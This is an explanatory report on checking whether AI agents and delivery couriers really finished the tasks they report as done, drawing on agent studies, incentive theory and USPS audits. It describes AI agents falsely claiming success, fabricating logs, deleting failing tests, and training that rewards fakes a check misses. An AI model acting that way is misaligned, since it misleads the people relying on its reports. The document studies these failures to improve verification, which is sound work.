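# Verifying that AI agents have finished the tasks they report as done

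## What a completion signal is and how it can be false

A completion signal is whatever a customer, employer, platform or training process relies on to treat a task as done. It can be a barcode scan, a photograph, a database entry, a customer's reply or the worker's own word. Delivery companies depend on such signals because no manager is there to see the delivery. Companies that give work to AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) also depend on them, because few people check everything the agents do. In both cases, whoever does the task usually also supplies the signal, and can often supply it without doing the task.

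A customer can look up a parcel, read "delivered" and find nothing at the door. *Package Delivery Scanning* (2017), an audit of the US Postal Service by its Office of Inspector General, describes one way this can happen. At some post offices, carriers and supervisors entered final scans for undelivered parcels on an end-of-day list of unfinished deliveries. A software agent can make a similar false report. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a study of simulated service calls, Advani (2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that tells a passenger it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, although the database has no record of a refund.

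Checking whether a task is done involves four separate things. The task as intended is what the principal (the person or organisation that wants the work done) had in mind, such as a parcel delivered to the right person or money refunded to the right card. The state of the world is where the parcel or money is now. Evidence is anything that helps establish that state, such as a signature, a GPS position or a row in a payments table. The completion claim is the worker's or agent's statement that the task is done, and a principal with nothing else to go on is using that claim as the completion signal. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, separates claim from state with a similar example. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A state check is a test that reads the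 database, file or sensor and ignores the agent's account.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a state check as a condition C on S′, the state of the world after the agent has acted. The action succeeds if and only if C(S′) = 1, meaning that every expected effect is present and correct. For an invoice, C requires that the database contains a row with the right invoice number and amount. Software cannot work out C from the agent's action alone, so an engineer has to write it for each kind of task, and the check will miss anything the engineer leaves out.

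### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. By itself it only produces text, but it can act through tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes the name of an action (look up a booking, edit a file, issue a refund) in a prescribed format, and ordinary software runs the action and returns the result to the model. A model that works in this loop is a language-model agent. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

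The software surrounding the model is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the equation agent = model + harness and lists the harness's jobs, which include building the prompt, processing the model's answers and calling the tools. The harness also records every message, tool call and tool result in order, and this record is called the trajectory.

When judging a completion signal, it matters that the model writes the messages and tool calls in a trajectory, while the tool results come from outside it. If an agent says in its last message that it issued a refund, and the trajectory contains no refund call or only one that returned an error, a reader can see that something is wrong without opening the airline's database. However, a tool result is only as independent of the model as the tool that produced it. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared models and harnesses,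 and none of the harnesses showed the agent the criterion for accepting its work. Each agent had to devise its own test, so the evidence behind its final check came from the agent.

### Who enters a delivery status

Couriers usually accept a job, travel to the pickup point, collect the goods, then travel to the customer and either deliver or record a failed attempt. Uber's *Delivery Status Webhook*, a technical page for businesses that receive automatic delivery updates, gives the trigger for each status, and most of the triggers are actions the courier takes by hand in the app. DoorDash's *Webhooks for deliveries* uses similar wording for its arrival events, in which the "Dasher" (courier) has "confirmed" the arrival.

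Parcel firms put more weight on failed delivery attempts. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev, 2026) describes the routine at a large Indian firm. Couriers collect parcels from a delivery centre each morning and enter a remark in a phone app after each attempt. If an attempt fails, they choose a reason from a list, such as "consignee unavailable" or "entry restricted area". Undelivered parcels go back to the centre in the evening and, after three failed attempts, to the merchant. A courier can also choose one of these reasons without going near the address, and Arora and colleagues call this a fake remark.

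US Postal Service carriers scan a parcel's barcode at the delivery address. This "stop-the-clock" scan records either a delivery or a failed attempt, with codes for a refusal, a blocked mailbox or the lack of a secure place to leave the item. The Postal Service measures its speed from acceptance to the first such scan, so a failed attempt ends the measured time just as a delivery does.

| Step | Who or what sets the status | Example |
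|---|---|---|
| Accept the job | The courier, by accepting an offer in the app | Uber |
| Come near the address | Software, when GPS places the courier one minute away | Uber |
| Arrive | The courier, by confirming arrival | DoorDash |
| Collect | The courier, by a swipe in the app | Uber |
| Deliver | The courier, by a swipe in the app | Uber |
| Record a failed attempt | The courier, by choosing a reason from a list | The Indian firm that Arora and colleagues describe |

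An automatic status can also be wrong. The Postal Service's system generates "Out for Delivery" without a scan by the carrier. According to the 2017 audit, it uses a GPS outline of the post office to tell when the carrier has left. Because the system tracks the carrier, a parcel can get this status even if it stayed at the post office. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Package Tracking Messaging* describes parcels for which this happened.

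Uber lets businesses ask for a photograph, a signature, a barcode scan or a PIN in addition to the courier's swipe. The courier takes the photograph, so it comes from the same person who claims the delivery is done. But if only the customer has the PIN, the courier has to get it from them. Such evidence from the intended recipient, whether a person or a system, is called counterparty confirmation.

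### Done or not done, claimed or not claimed

Setting the state of the world against the claim gives four cases.

| | Claimed as done | Not claimed as done |
|---|---|---|
| **Done** | True success | Unreported success |
| **Not done** | False success | Honest failure |

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) compare two yes-or-no judgements. The first, φ_exec, is whether the trajectory supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The second, φ_report, is whether the final report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is faithful when the two are equal and overstated when φ_exec < φ_report. Advani's comparison is slightly different because it sets the claim against the final state of the database. Suppose an agent cannot open the file it was supposed to use, takes the figures from somewhere else and does not disclose this. If the figures happen to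 be right, the work will pass a state check, but Xu and colleagues would still count the report as unfaithful. Which comparison a principal should care about depends on whether the task as intended included using that file.

An attempt counts as an honest failure only if the agent reports that the task is not done, so an attempt with no report falls outside the table. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, has the agent end an attempt by calling a "done" function with a report and a yes-or-no success claim. It counts attempts without a claim separately, because an agent that runs out of budget can't make one. Honest failure also requires a way to report it. Until July 2017, only supervisors at the Postal Service could enter a status for a delayed parcel that did not stop the clock on its delivery time. A software update then gave carriers on the street such a status,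 called "Return to Post Office Not Attempted".

Unreported success is often harmful. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes simulated robots that reach the goal but keep moving and never report it. The failure can also occur after a worker has reported completion. In *DAIEM* (2025), a study of an informal online market, delivery workers must update the status to get paid, and one of them describes finished deliveries that still show as "pending" after the update. To clear them, the worker has to visit the hub in the evening with proof.

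### How a signal goes wrong

Some false signals are plain mistakes, such as when a courier scans the wrong one of two similar parcels or an agent misreads a tool result. *Finding the Right Fit* includes cases in which the agent noticed a discrepancy during its own checks and blamed it on something outside the work, such as a defect in the test it had written.

Omissions are harder to spot because every sentence in the report may be true. Xu and colleagues count an agent as unfaithful if it uses a substitute source without disclosing it, or if it guesses a default answer. They would count the same episode as faithful if the agent had disclosed the substitute.

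A claim can also come too early. The postal auditors found that some carriers scanned parcels as "delivered" inside the post office or while loading the vehicle, typically when many parcels were going to one address. Such a parcel may well reach the customer the same day, in which case the status is false for a few hours and then becomes true.

Fabricated evidence is worse for the principal, because the obvious response to a doubtful claim is to ask for more evidence. A courier can sign in the customer's place, and an agent can write a log for a test it never ran. Evidence can be false even when the delivery did happen. When scanners failed on the route, carriers commonly photographed the barcodes with their own phones and scanned the pictures back at the office, so the system recorded the wrong time and place.

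Tampering means altering the check itself. An agent with permission to edit a project's tests can delete the one that fails, and the remaining tests will then pass.

Work can also satisfy a check without achieving the check's purpose. In the invoice example, a check that tests only whether the row exists will accept an invoice with the wrong amount. This is a false acceptance, because the check passes work that was not done. The Postal Service's end-of-day list had the same weakness. It was meant to show which parcels were still outstanding, but any stop-the-clock scan took a parcel off it, and staff at some post offices cleared parcels by entering codes such as "blocked receptacle". A check can also make the opposite error, a false rejection, if it reads the database before a finished change has become visible and so rejects work that was done.

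A wrong report does not by itself show that anyone meant to deceive. Xu and colleagues say explicitly that they do not treat the mismatch as evidence of intentional deception. *Done, But Not Sure* suggests that robot agents that report success after making no progress may be misjudging the state of the task, or may be using the report as their default way of ending a run. The robots' behaviour alone does not show which explanation is correct. Advani notes two agent designs that write "success" whenever they finish, whatever the outcome, so their status field carries no information about the work. Couriers' false reports can also have innocent causes, such as weak wireless signals that delay a scan and tall buildings that block GPS. The customer still has no parcel, but the cause affects the remedy, since disciplining a carrier will not fix a network fault.

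### What depends on the signal

Payment often depends on a completion signal. Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges $0.99 for each "resolution" by its support agent, Fin. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains that a resolution counts when the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. The signal is therefore mostly the customer's silence, so a frustrated customer who leaves also counts, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge.

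An agent may also signal completion by closing a support ticket, and that signal then becomes part of the state that a later check reads. Anthropic's guide sketches a test for a refund request that checks for both a ticket marked "resolved" and a refund marked "processed". Both are needed because an agent with access to the ticket system can close the ticket whether or not any money has moved.

In automated work, the completion signal often starts the next step without human involvement. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes Agent2Agent, a standard for delegating work from one agent to another. A task under this standard ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The delegating agent cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. In the sample code, the working agent itself sends "completed", with the text "Done!". This message is both the agent's claim that it has finished and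 the signal that leads the requesting program to treat the task as finished.

The last use of completion signals is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the attempts that count as done, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the scoring procedure accepts a false success, training reinforces the behaviour that produced it. This can do wider harm than a wrongly closed ticket, which affects one customer, because a habit learned in training can turn up in any later job.

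## Theory: when faking pays and when extra evidence helps

The simplest theory of false success treats it as a choice between two costs. Take a courier who ends a shift with one parcel still in the van. Admitting that the parcel is undelivered costs the courier h, which might include a lost fee, a worse rating and an unpleasant talk with a supervisor. Marking it as delivered costs F if the firm finds out, which happens with probability p, and nothing otherwise. The expected cost of faking is p times F, so faking pays when

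pF < h

If a courier loses $5 for an admission and $40 for a discovered fake, and the firm discovers one fake in ten, faking costs the courier $4 on average, which is $1 less than admitting. The firm can make faking cost more than admitting by discovering 15% of fakes, raising the penalty to $60 or cutting the cost of an admission to $3.

Changing h can be easier than changing detection or penalties, which firms worried about fraud may think of first. A form with no option for "I did not get to this one" makes h high even under a lenient supervisor. The Indian couriers who entered fake remarks were avoiding this kind of admission.

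Cutting h too far can discourage workers from finishing tasks they could complete. A courier who could deliver a parcel with $2 worth of effort will do so only if both h and pF are more than $2. If h is zero, the courier can drop every inconvenient parcel and admit it without penalty. For tasks the worker can finish, the firm therefore wants c < h < pF, where c is the cost of doing the work. If the task is impossible, for example because the address does not exist, there is no effort to encourage and h can be zero. But the firm then has to know which tasks were impossible, and it often learns that from the worker.

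### How much checking is enough

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) applied similar reasoning to crime. In his model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of the best other use of their time. The expected utility is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where p is the probability of being punished, Y is the income from the offence and f is the punishment. The courier's inequality is the special case of someone who is indifferent to risk.

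If offenders are risk-neutral, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment makes no difference to them but saves money on policing. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy would then be to catch almost nobody and punish those few very heavily. He also noted that judges commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his model would mean that offenders like risk.

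For completion signals, the more practical drawback of heavy penalties is that checks are sometimes wrong. If a check wrongly flags 2% of finished deliveries, a $40 penalty costs an honest courier 80 cents per delivery on average. A $1,000 penalty would cost $20, probably more than the fee.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts in which one party sees an outcome, such as a project's profit, and the other can learn it only through a costly check, which the informed party pays for. The contract states in advance which reports lead to a check and how much money changes hands. Every unchecked report must carry the same payment, because otherwise the informed party would give whichever one cost least. When the contract fixes exactly which reports lead to a check, the best contract looks like a loan. The borrower pays a set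 amount, and the lender checks only when the borrower reports a low outcome and asks to pay less.

The lender checks low reports because a dishonest borrower would want to give them. A dishonest courier would want to report "delivered", or perhaps "customer unavailable", so those reports need checking, while "I did not go" mostly doesn't.

Townsend also found that random checks can do better than fixed ones, because the threat of a check can keep people honest even when most reports go unchecked. In the courier example, if the firm checks a share a of reports and each check exposes a fake with probability d, then p = a × d, and faking stops paying once a reaches h/(dF). With h at $5 and F at $40, the firm must check 12.5% of reports if its checks never miss a fake, and 15.6% if they miss one in five. This works only if the courier can't predict which reports the firm will check.

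Townsend assumes that checks are perfect when they happen, and some recent models of AI delegation make even more optimistic assumptions. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), which models a customer who cannot see how much effort a language model puts in, assumes in its main analysis that verification is free. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI output can look competent without being accurate, so the customer has to check it. How much work this takes depends on how well the customer knows the subject and understands AI.

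### When a second signal adds something

If a firm already has one signal, is it worth collecting another? Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave a general answer, which economists call the informativeness principle. Suppose the principal sees an outcome x and could also see a signal y. The signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the worker's action that x does not already carry. It is worthless when, for a given x, y has the same distribution whatever the worker did. In symbols, y is worthless when the joint density of x and y given action a splits into two factors,

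f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · k(x; a)

so that a appears only in a factor without y.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates this with burglary insurance. A break-in is evidence about whether the customer took precautions. If precautions affect only the chance of a break-in, the value of the stolen goods adds no further evidence about them. The insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss.

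A very noisy signal can still be useful if it costs little to collect, and it can describe the worker's circumstances rather than the worker. In the 1979 paper, a repairman's contract improves if the owner can tell whether a machine broke down because of a part outside the repairman's control. Similarly, a log of network outages could help a delivery firm distinguish couriers who were unable to scan from those who could have but didn't.

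*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* says the principle is widely regarded as the most robust result in this field. But the 1979 model takes the link between the worker's action and the signal as given. A courier who photographs a parcel on the doorstep and then takes it away has broken that link. The photo was informative about couriers who weren't trying to deceive the firm, and the firm may have measured its accuracy on them.

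Suppose that workers have finished 90% of the tasks they report as done, and that a check passes 98% of done tasks and 20% of undone ones. Out of 1,000 reported tasks, 900 are done and 882 of those pass, while 20 of the 100 undone tasks also pass. A pass therefore raises the chance that a task is done from 90% to 882/902, or about 97.8%. The table shows the effect of adding a second check with the same error rates and accepting a task only if it passes both.

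| Checks | Done tasks accepted (of 900) | Undone tasks accepted (of 100) | Accepted tasks that are done |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| One check | 882 | 20 | 97.8% |
| Two independent checks | 864 | 4 | 99.5% |
| Two checks with partly shared errors | 864 | 12 | 98.6% |
| A check and a copy of it | 882 | 20 | 97.8% |

The odds that the task is done start at 9 to 1. Each independent pass multiplies them by 0.98/0.20, or 4.9, so they rise to about 44 to 1 after one pass and about 216 to 1 after two. The copy leaves the odds unchanged. In the row with partly shared errors, the second check loses most of its benefit because it accepts 60% of the undone tasks that got past the first.

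Two checks are independent here if, among undone tasks, a pass on one does not make a pass on the other more likely, and the same holds among done tasks. Two good checks will still agree most of the time, because both respond to whether the task is done. They are less useful together when they fail on the same tasks. A courier's swipe and photograph can fail together because both come from the courier, whereas a PIN comes from the customer.

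The second independent check also doubles the number of finished tasks wrongly rejected, from 18 to about 36. The figures depend on how often workers finish their tasks. If only half of the reported tasks are done, a single pass gives 83% confidence instead of 97.8%.

AI judges are often far from independent. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested eight judge models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them. A majority vote over repeated calls to one judge can even make matters worse. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer on 90% of calls and each wrong one on 60%, and half the answers are correct. After one call, 60% of the accepted answers are correct. With a majority vote over very many calls, every answer gets more than half the votes, so the judge accepts everything and the figure falls to 50%.

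Iyengar proves the general result that voting lowers the best attainable precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judge models met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. So a firm can't assume that more judges will help or hurt without testing them on tasks where it knows the answer.

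### Rewarding only what can be measured

Tying pay to a fairly accurate signal can still do damage if the signal does not cover every part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort between several activities, so that more effort on one makes effort on the others harder. One of their examples is home remodelling, where contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive. The homeowner can measure the completion date but has no good measure of courtesy or attention to detail. If those qualities are essential, a bonus for speed draws effort away from them, and the best contract in the model is a fixed price. This holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk, but it relies on the contractor being willing to do some decent work without a bonus.

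In his 2016 lecture, Holmström treats manipulation as one of these competing activities. The principal pays for a measure x = e₁ + e₂, but only e₁ is real work and e₂ merely raises the measure. To see how strong the reward should be, assume that real work costs the worker e₁²/2 and manipulation costs m·e₂²/2, where a larger m means that faking is harder. If the principal pays a rate α per unit of x, with each unit of real work worth 1, the worker chooses e₁ = α and e₂ = α/m. The rate that gives the largest total benefit is then

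α = m/(m + 1)

If faking is as hard as working (m = 1), the best rate is half the value of the work, and half of the measured output is fake. If m is 9, the best rate is 90% of the value, and a tenth of the output is fake. The exact numbers depend on the cost functions, which are only an illustration, but it is plausible much more widely that a firm can safely attach more pay to a completion signal that is harder to fake.

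Holmström's real example is the US bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales every day and rewarded them for selling more products. Some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. The bank counted each new account as a completed sale, and the managers who were rewarded for sales could open accounts themselves.

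### What retries do

So far each task has had one chance to pass, but software agents can often submit work, read the error message and submit again. If each try at an undone task independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n tries passes is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 49% for three tries and 89% for ten.

In the earlier example, ten tries would let through about 89 of the 100 undone tasks and nearly all of the 900 done ones. Only 91% of accepted tasks would then be done, barely more than with no check. The check has the same error rates on each try as before, but a final "pass" is now weak evidence. A principal who sees only the final result can't tell that it is weak, so they also need to know the number of tries.

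Retries without a penalty also change the faking inequality. If a rejected fake leads only to another try, F is close to zero, and faking is the better choice for the agent whenever admitting the task is unfinished carries any penalty.

The 89% figure depends on the tries being independent. If a check instead always missed the same fifth of undone tasks and always caught the rest, its average error rate would still be 20%, but ten tries would get no more undone tasks through than one. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Iyengar gives an example involving correct answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves the average problem in a set of 128 mathematics problems on 27% of its tries. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Using the measured solve rate for each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44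 of the problems.

Retries have a good side too, since an agent may actually finish the task on a later try. Iyengar derives how far this can go when the tries are independent and the system picks at random among the accepted ones. Let a be the probability that a try is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. The chance of ending up with correct work after N tries is

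S = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

which can never exceed a/s. With the check used above, an agent that gets a task right on 30% of tries has a ceiling of 67.7%. For a harder task that it gets right on 5% of tries, the ceiling is 20.5%, and nearly all the other runs end in a false acceptance.

This is a problem for programming agents, which rely heavily on unit tests (small programs that check whether code produces the expected output). *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that these tests can accept wrong code and reject correct code. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigned a penalty to each false acceptance and found that the benefit of further tries soon shrank and then turned negative. The first few tries solve the easy tasks, and the remaining hard ones are more likely to produce false acceptances.

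### Training against a check

Training resembles a very long series of retries in which the model keeps whatever worked. Suppose that a training procedure gives a reward of 1 when the check passes, a penalty of k when it catches a false success, and a reward of r for an honest admission. On a task that the model has not done, a fake earns (1 − p) − pk on average. Training favours faking over admitting when this is more than r, which rearranges to

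p(1 + k) < 1 − r

This is the courier's inequality with F = 1 + k and h = 1 − r. The simplest scheme gives 1 for a pass and 0 for everything else, so F and h both equal 1, and faking beats admitting unless the check catches every fake. If the check catches 80% of fakes, admitting becomes the better choice with either a penalty above 0.25 for a caught fake or a reward above 0.2 for an honest admission. Models trained on flawed rewards are therefore in a similar position to couriers whose app leaves them worse off for reporting honestly.

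*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's model to training. It says an AI model has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, so the theory does not require the AI model to want the reward. The paper calls p(r_A − r_M) − Ω the deterrence margin, where p is the probability of an audit, r_A is the reward for good behaviour, r_M is the reward (usually negative) for misbehaviour that an audit catches, and Ω is the extra gain from misbehaving. Training pushes towards good behaviour when the margin is positive.

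Agarwal and colleagues also train the auditor. As the model under audit improves, the auditor finds less to catch but still loses reward for each audit, so it audits less. At equilibrium in their basic model, the audit rate is Ω/(r_A − r_M), so a heavier penalty leads to fewer audits. To address this, they propose adjusting the rewards throughout training. A firm that pays its human inspectors per fraud found might have the same problem.

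If some kinds of fake are easier to catch than others, training discourages the kinds for which pF is greater than h and encourages the kinds for which it is smaller. Over time the mix shifts towards fakes that the check misses, so p falls even though the check hasn't changed. Suppose a fifth of a model's fakes are of a kind that always passes. If training turns all its fakes into that kind, the check accepts 98% of done tasks and 100% of undone ones, and a pass becomes very weak evidence that the task is undone.

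A check's error rate can also change even if no model is trained against it. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding that tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when a more capable model wrote them. A firm that measured its check on last year's model may therefore overestimate how reliable the check is now.

### How well the theory fits people and AI models

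Fines and shame fit couriers fairly well because a courier has wages to lose, colleagues who might find out and a memory of the last reprimand. A language model has no wages, and in an ordinary deployment it may have no memory of earlier jobs. A threat of punishment in its instructions is more text to process, which may well change its behaviour, but tests are needed to measure the size and direction of the effect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes this a condition of good design: a contract is an incentive only if the agent's way of choosing actions can respond to it, and designers should measure that response instead of assuming it. A fine can still work on the company that built the model, because the company can change the training.

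Other parts of the theory matter more for models than for people. An agent can submit ten versions of a file in a few minutes, while a courier who tried ten fake deliveries of one parcel would be noticed. Two copies of a model also have the same weights and tend to share blind spots, unlike two couriers, whose different habits lead to different mistakes. Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, small models from Meta and Google, had a correlation of 0.80 across mathematics problems.

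A more basic objection is that a model does not weigh the downsides of its actions at all. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, studied 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules and compared them with theories from criminology. They avoid the word "crime" because it implies an intent that they do not attribute to the systems. They expect theories about opportunities and controls to carry over to AI more easily than theories that depend on human emotions or social ties. They also point to experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring, much as the argument about hard-to-catch fakes would predict. Their analysis shows that these comparisons are plausible, but it was not meant to test what caused the incidents.

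The evidence on how models respond to incentives is mixed. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports that when models played an economic game about hidden effort, more deliberation brought their choices closer to those predicted for rational players. It also reports that in a simulated shopping task, a model's earlier alignment training could override the user's preferences. People aren't perfectly rational either, and Becker denied that his approach required perfect knowledge or very fast calculation. For models, the inequality seems much safer as a description of what training and retries will favour than as a forecast of how a particular model will react to a particular threat.

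The inequality doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as misreading a tool result, because the agent doesn't choose to make them. The arithmetic of combining checks still applies, because it uses only the rates at which finished and unfinished tasks pass, whatever the reason for the wrong report.

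## Audits and company records of false courier reports

Whether a false report benefits a courier depends on how often the firm catches false reports and on what the courier loses by admitting that a parcel is undelivered. Delivery records provide some evidence on both. The US Postal Service's auditors have compared carriers' scans with GPS data for about a decade, and a large Indian delivery firm uses an algorithm to flag its couriers' fake remarks.

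### Suspected false scans in Chicago

The USPS Office of Inspector General began its Chicago audit, published in March 2016, after its investigators heard that carriers there might be falsifying delivery scans. The auditors chose 30 delivery units (the post offices from which carriers start their routes) with many scans at odd times: between midnight and 8 a.m., within ten minutes of the carrier's departure, or after 7 p.m. These units had scanned 15.4 million parcels in ten months.

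GPS data showed that carriers made 10,181 delivery scans at the post office before leaving on their routes. The auditors called these scans false because they saw no justification for them. Another 71,434 scans took place at the office before or after the carrier's route. Some of these were for customers who pay to collect their mail there, and the auditors couldn't separate them from the false ones. A further 296,219 scans had no location because the carrier had an older scanner without GPS or something blocked the signal.

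About 0.07% of the parcels had a clearly false scan. The share rises to 0.5% if every ambiguous scan was false too, and to 2.5% if every scan without a location was also false. Even the highest figure leaves out false scans at ordinary hours, such as when a carrier marks a parcel as delivered at noon while driving past the house.

Some carriers told the auditors that they scanned parcels at the office for convenience or to save time on their routes. Managers at 18 of the 30 units said there was also pressure from senior management, which had instructed them to clear the end-of-day list of unfinished deliveries so that missed deliveries would not count as scanning failures. Official guidance described the list as for information only, but senior managers used it to judge each unit's performance.

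### The nationwide scanning audit

The USPS Office of Inspector General extended this work to the rest of the country in its October 2017 audit. Carriers had scanned more than 2 billion parcels between July and December 2016. The auditors selected the 25.5 million stop-the-clock scans made between 7 p.m. and the carrier's departure the next morning, so their sample was not random. They excluded types that staff can properly enter at a post office, such as deliveries to post office boxes, and looked up where each remaining scan took place.

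| Location of the scan | Scans | Share of the 25.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the delivery unit | 15.3 million | 60% |
| At the delivery unit | 1.9 million | 7% |
| Unknown | 8.3 million | 33% |

The auditors classed the 1.9 million scans at delivery units as improper and did not question the 15.3 million elsewhere. The improper scans made up 7% of scans at suspicious hours and were equal to about 0.09% of all 2 billion parcels. Adding every scan with an unknown location would raise the share of all parcels to 0.5%.

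Management disputed the method, arguing that carriers have legitimate reasons to scan some items at the office. The auditors replied that they had already excluded those. Management also said the questioned scans were only 0.03% of all scans. That figure seems to be based on the 35.5 million scans a day that staff make at delivery units, about three times the daily number of parcels. Still, management was right that improper scans were a small fraction of the total. GAO's *U.S. Postal Service*, a review by the US Congress's audit office using fiscal year 2018 data, also describes missed or inaccurate scans as a small percentage. Large mailers told GAO they believed the Postal Service was generally scanning their items correctly.

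About 71% of the improper scans recorded a delivery. Nearly all the rest recorded a failed attempt, most often with the code for "no secure location available". At the 12 delivery units that the auditors visited, however, failed attempts made up 56% of the stop-the-clock scans after 7 p.m., which suggests that staff closing the day's list often falsely reported a failed attempt rather than a delivery. Staff at seven of the 12 units had cleared undelivered parcels with such scans. By September 2017, the Postal Service had suspended the end-of-day report.

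Other improper scans had more ordinary causes. At one unit, 58% of the 4,088 scans made at the office were for a single customer who received many parcels. Carriers who scanned photographs of barcodes after finishing their routes could have used a special mode to enter the correct time by hand, but some staff avoided that mode because the performance report counted every manual entry as a scanning failure.

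### Return visits

Later audits covered single post offices, then groups of them again. For *Delivery Scanning Issues* (2019), the USPS Office of Inspector General returned to Chicago to audit Lakeview Station, where staff had made 7,720 stop-the-clock scans at the office in four months, about 3% of the station's total. Carriers said it was easier to scan at the office when one apartment building could receive hundreds of parcels a day. The share is far above the national figure, but the auditors had used location data to find units with this problem, and they do not appear to have limited the count to the night and early morning.

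The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Field Operations Service Review* (August 2025) describes return visits to 21 of the 72 delivery units that auditors had examined in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. During these visits, in February and March 2025, the auditors found 133,863 delayed pieces of mail at 20 of the 21 units. The units had reported only 37,392, or 28%. Of those 20 units, ten had reported none, nine had reported too few and one had reported the correct number.

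These figures show how often an organisation fails to record its own unfinished work. They do not measure false scans by carriers, because unit managers make the reports and delayed mail includes letters as well as parcels. Carriers are supposed to list undelivered mail on a paper form, and managers must enter the volumes in a computer system. Staff skipped these steps because they lacked time, didn't know the rules or had other priorities. On Monday 10 March 2025, only a quarter of the country's 18,379 delivery units reported any delayed mail, although 70 of the 72 units in the earlier audits had some.

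Scanning had improved at 58 of the 72 units, where staff made fewer improper scans at the office in the last quarter of fiscal year 2024 than in the three months before the auditors' earlier visit. But carriers nationwide still made about 1.1 million stop-the-clock scans at their delivery units in February 2025. This does not show that the problem has grown since 2016, because the earlier audit's count of 1.9 million covered only particular hours.

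The improvement is also hard to attribute to the audits. Auditors had picked many of these units because their performance indicators were poor, and a unit picked in an unusually bad quarter will tend to look better later even if nobody changes anything. Comparing these units with similar unaudited ones would help separate this effect from that of the audits. Scanning improved at 13 of the 21 revisited units, a smaller share than in the full group of 72, and four of the five New Orleans units showed no improvement.

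Postal management rejected the findings on delayed mail and scanning, saying that the auditors had concentrated on underperforming units, which did not represent every part of the country, and that Monday is the heaviest day of the week. The auditors replied that a heavy day should lead more units to report delays, not fewer. That is a reasonable reply about the date, but it does not address the choice of sites. Because of that choice, 28% cannot be treated as a national reporting rate. The visits still show that underreporting persisted at units where managers already knew that auditors had found it.

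Management also rejected a proposal to let carriers record undelivered mail on their scanners instead of on paper. It argued that carriers and supervisors need to discuss the mail in person, and that carriers might otherwise bypass their supervisors. The auditors thought a digital form would make reporting more likely and could still require the supervisor's approval. WTKR's *USPS inspector general audit finds delayed mail, missing arrow keys* describes the auditors' February 2026 visit to four units in Virginia, where they again found delayed mail and improper scanning.

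### Fake remarks at an Indian delivery firm

Postal auditors mostly counted suspicious scans by place and time, but Arora and colleagues had daily records of individual couriers. Their study, published in *Management Science* in 2025, uses data from June to November 2019. After dropping couriers with very few working days, they had 852 couriers and 46,086 courier-days, with about 2.9 million parcels.

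These couriers correctly reported that parcels were undelivered but gave false reasons. Checking only whether the customer had the parcel would therefore not have exposed the false report. Each failed delivery wasted a day, and if it happened too often, the parcel might be returned to the merchant.

The firm's algorithm checks for fake remarks by comparing them with the courier's location at the time of entry and with phone records of calls to the customer. A remark of "consignee unavailable" is obviously suspicious if the courier entered it from several kilometres away without having called. The firm developed the rule over several years and keeps its logic secret so that couriers can't learn to satisfy it, for example by placing a very short call. Centre managers also telephone some customers at random to ask what happened. The firm avoids calling about every failed delivery because of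 the cost and the impression it might give customers.

Keeping the detection rule secret can slow down gaming but probably can't prevent it. Couriers learn each day which of their remarks the firm flagged as fake, so an observant courier could work out part of the rule by comparing those with the remarks that passed. Chinese platforms have tested location checks that couriers know about.

During the six months, 98.3% of the couriers entered at least one remark that the algorithm flagged. This shows that fake remarks were not limited to a few couriers, though a single flag was enough to count a courier, and some flags may have been wrong. The averages per courier-day are more informative.

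| Result | Parcels per day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 38.94 | 61.8% |
| Genuine failure | 19.62 | 31.1% |
| Fake remark | 2.70 | 4.3% |
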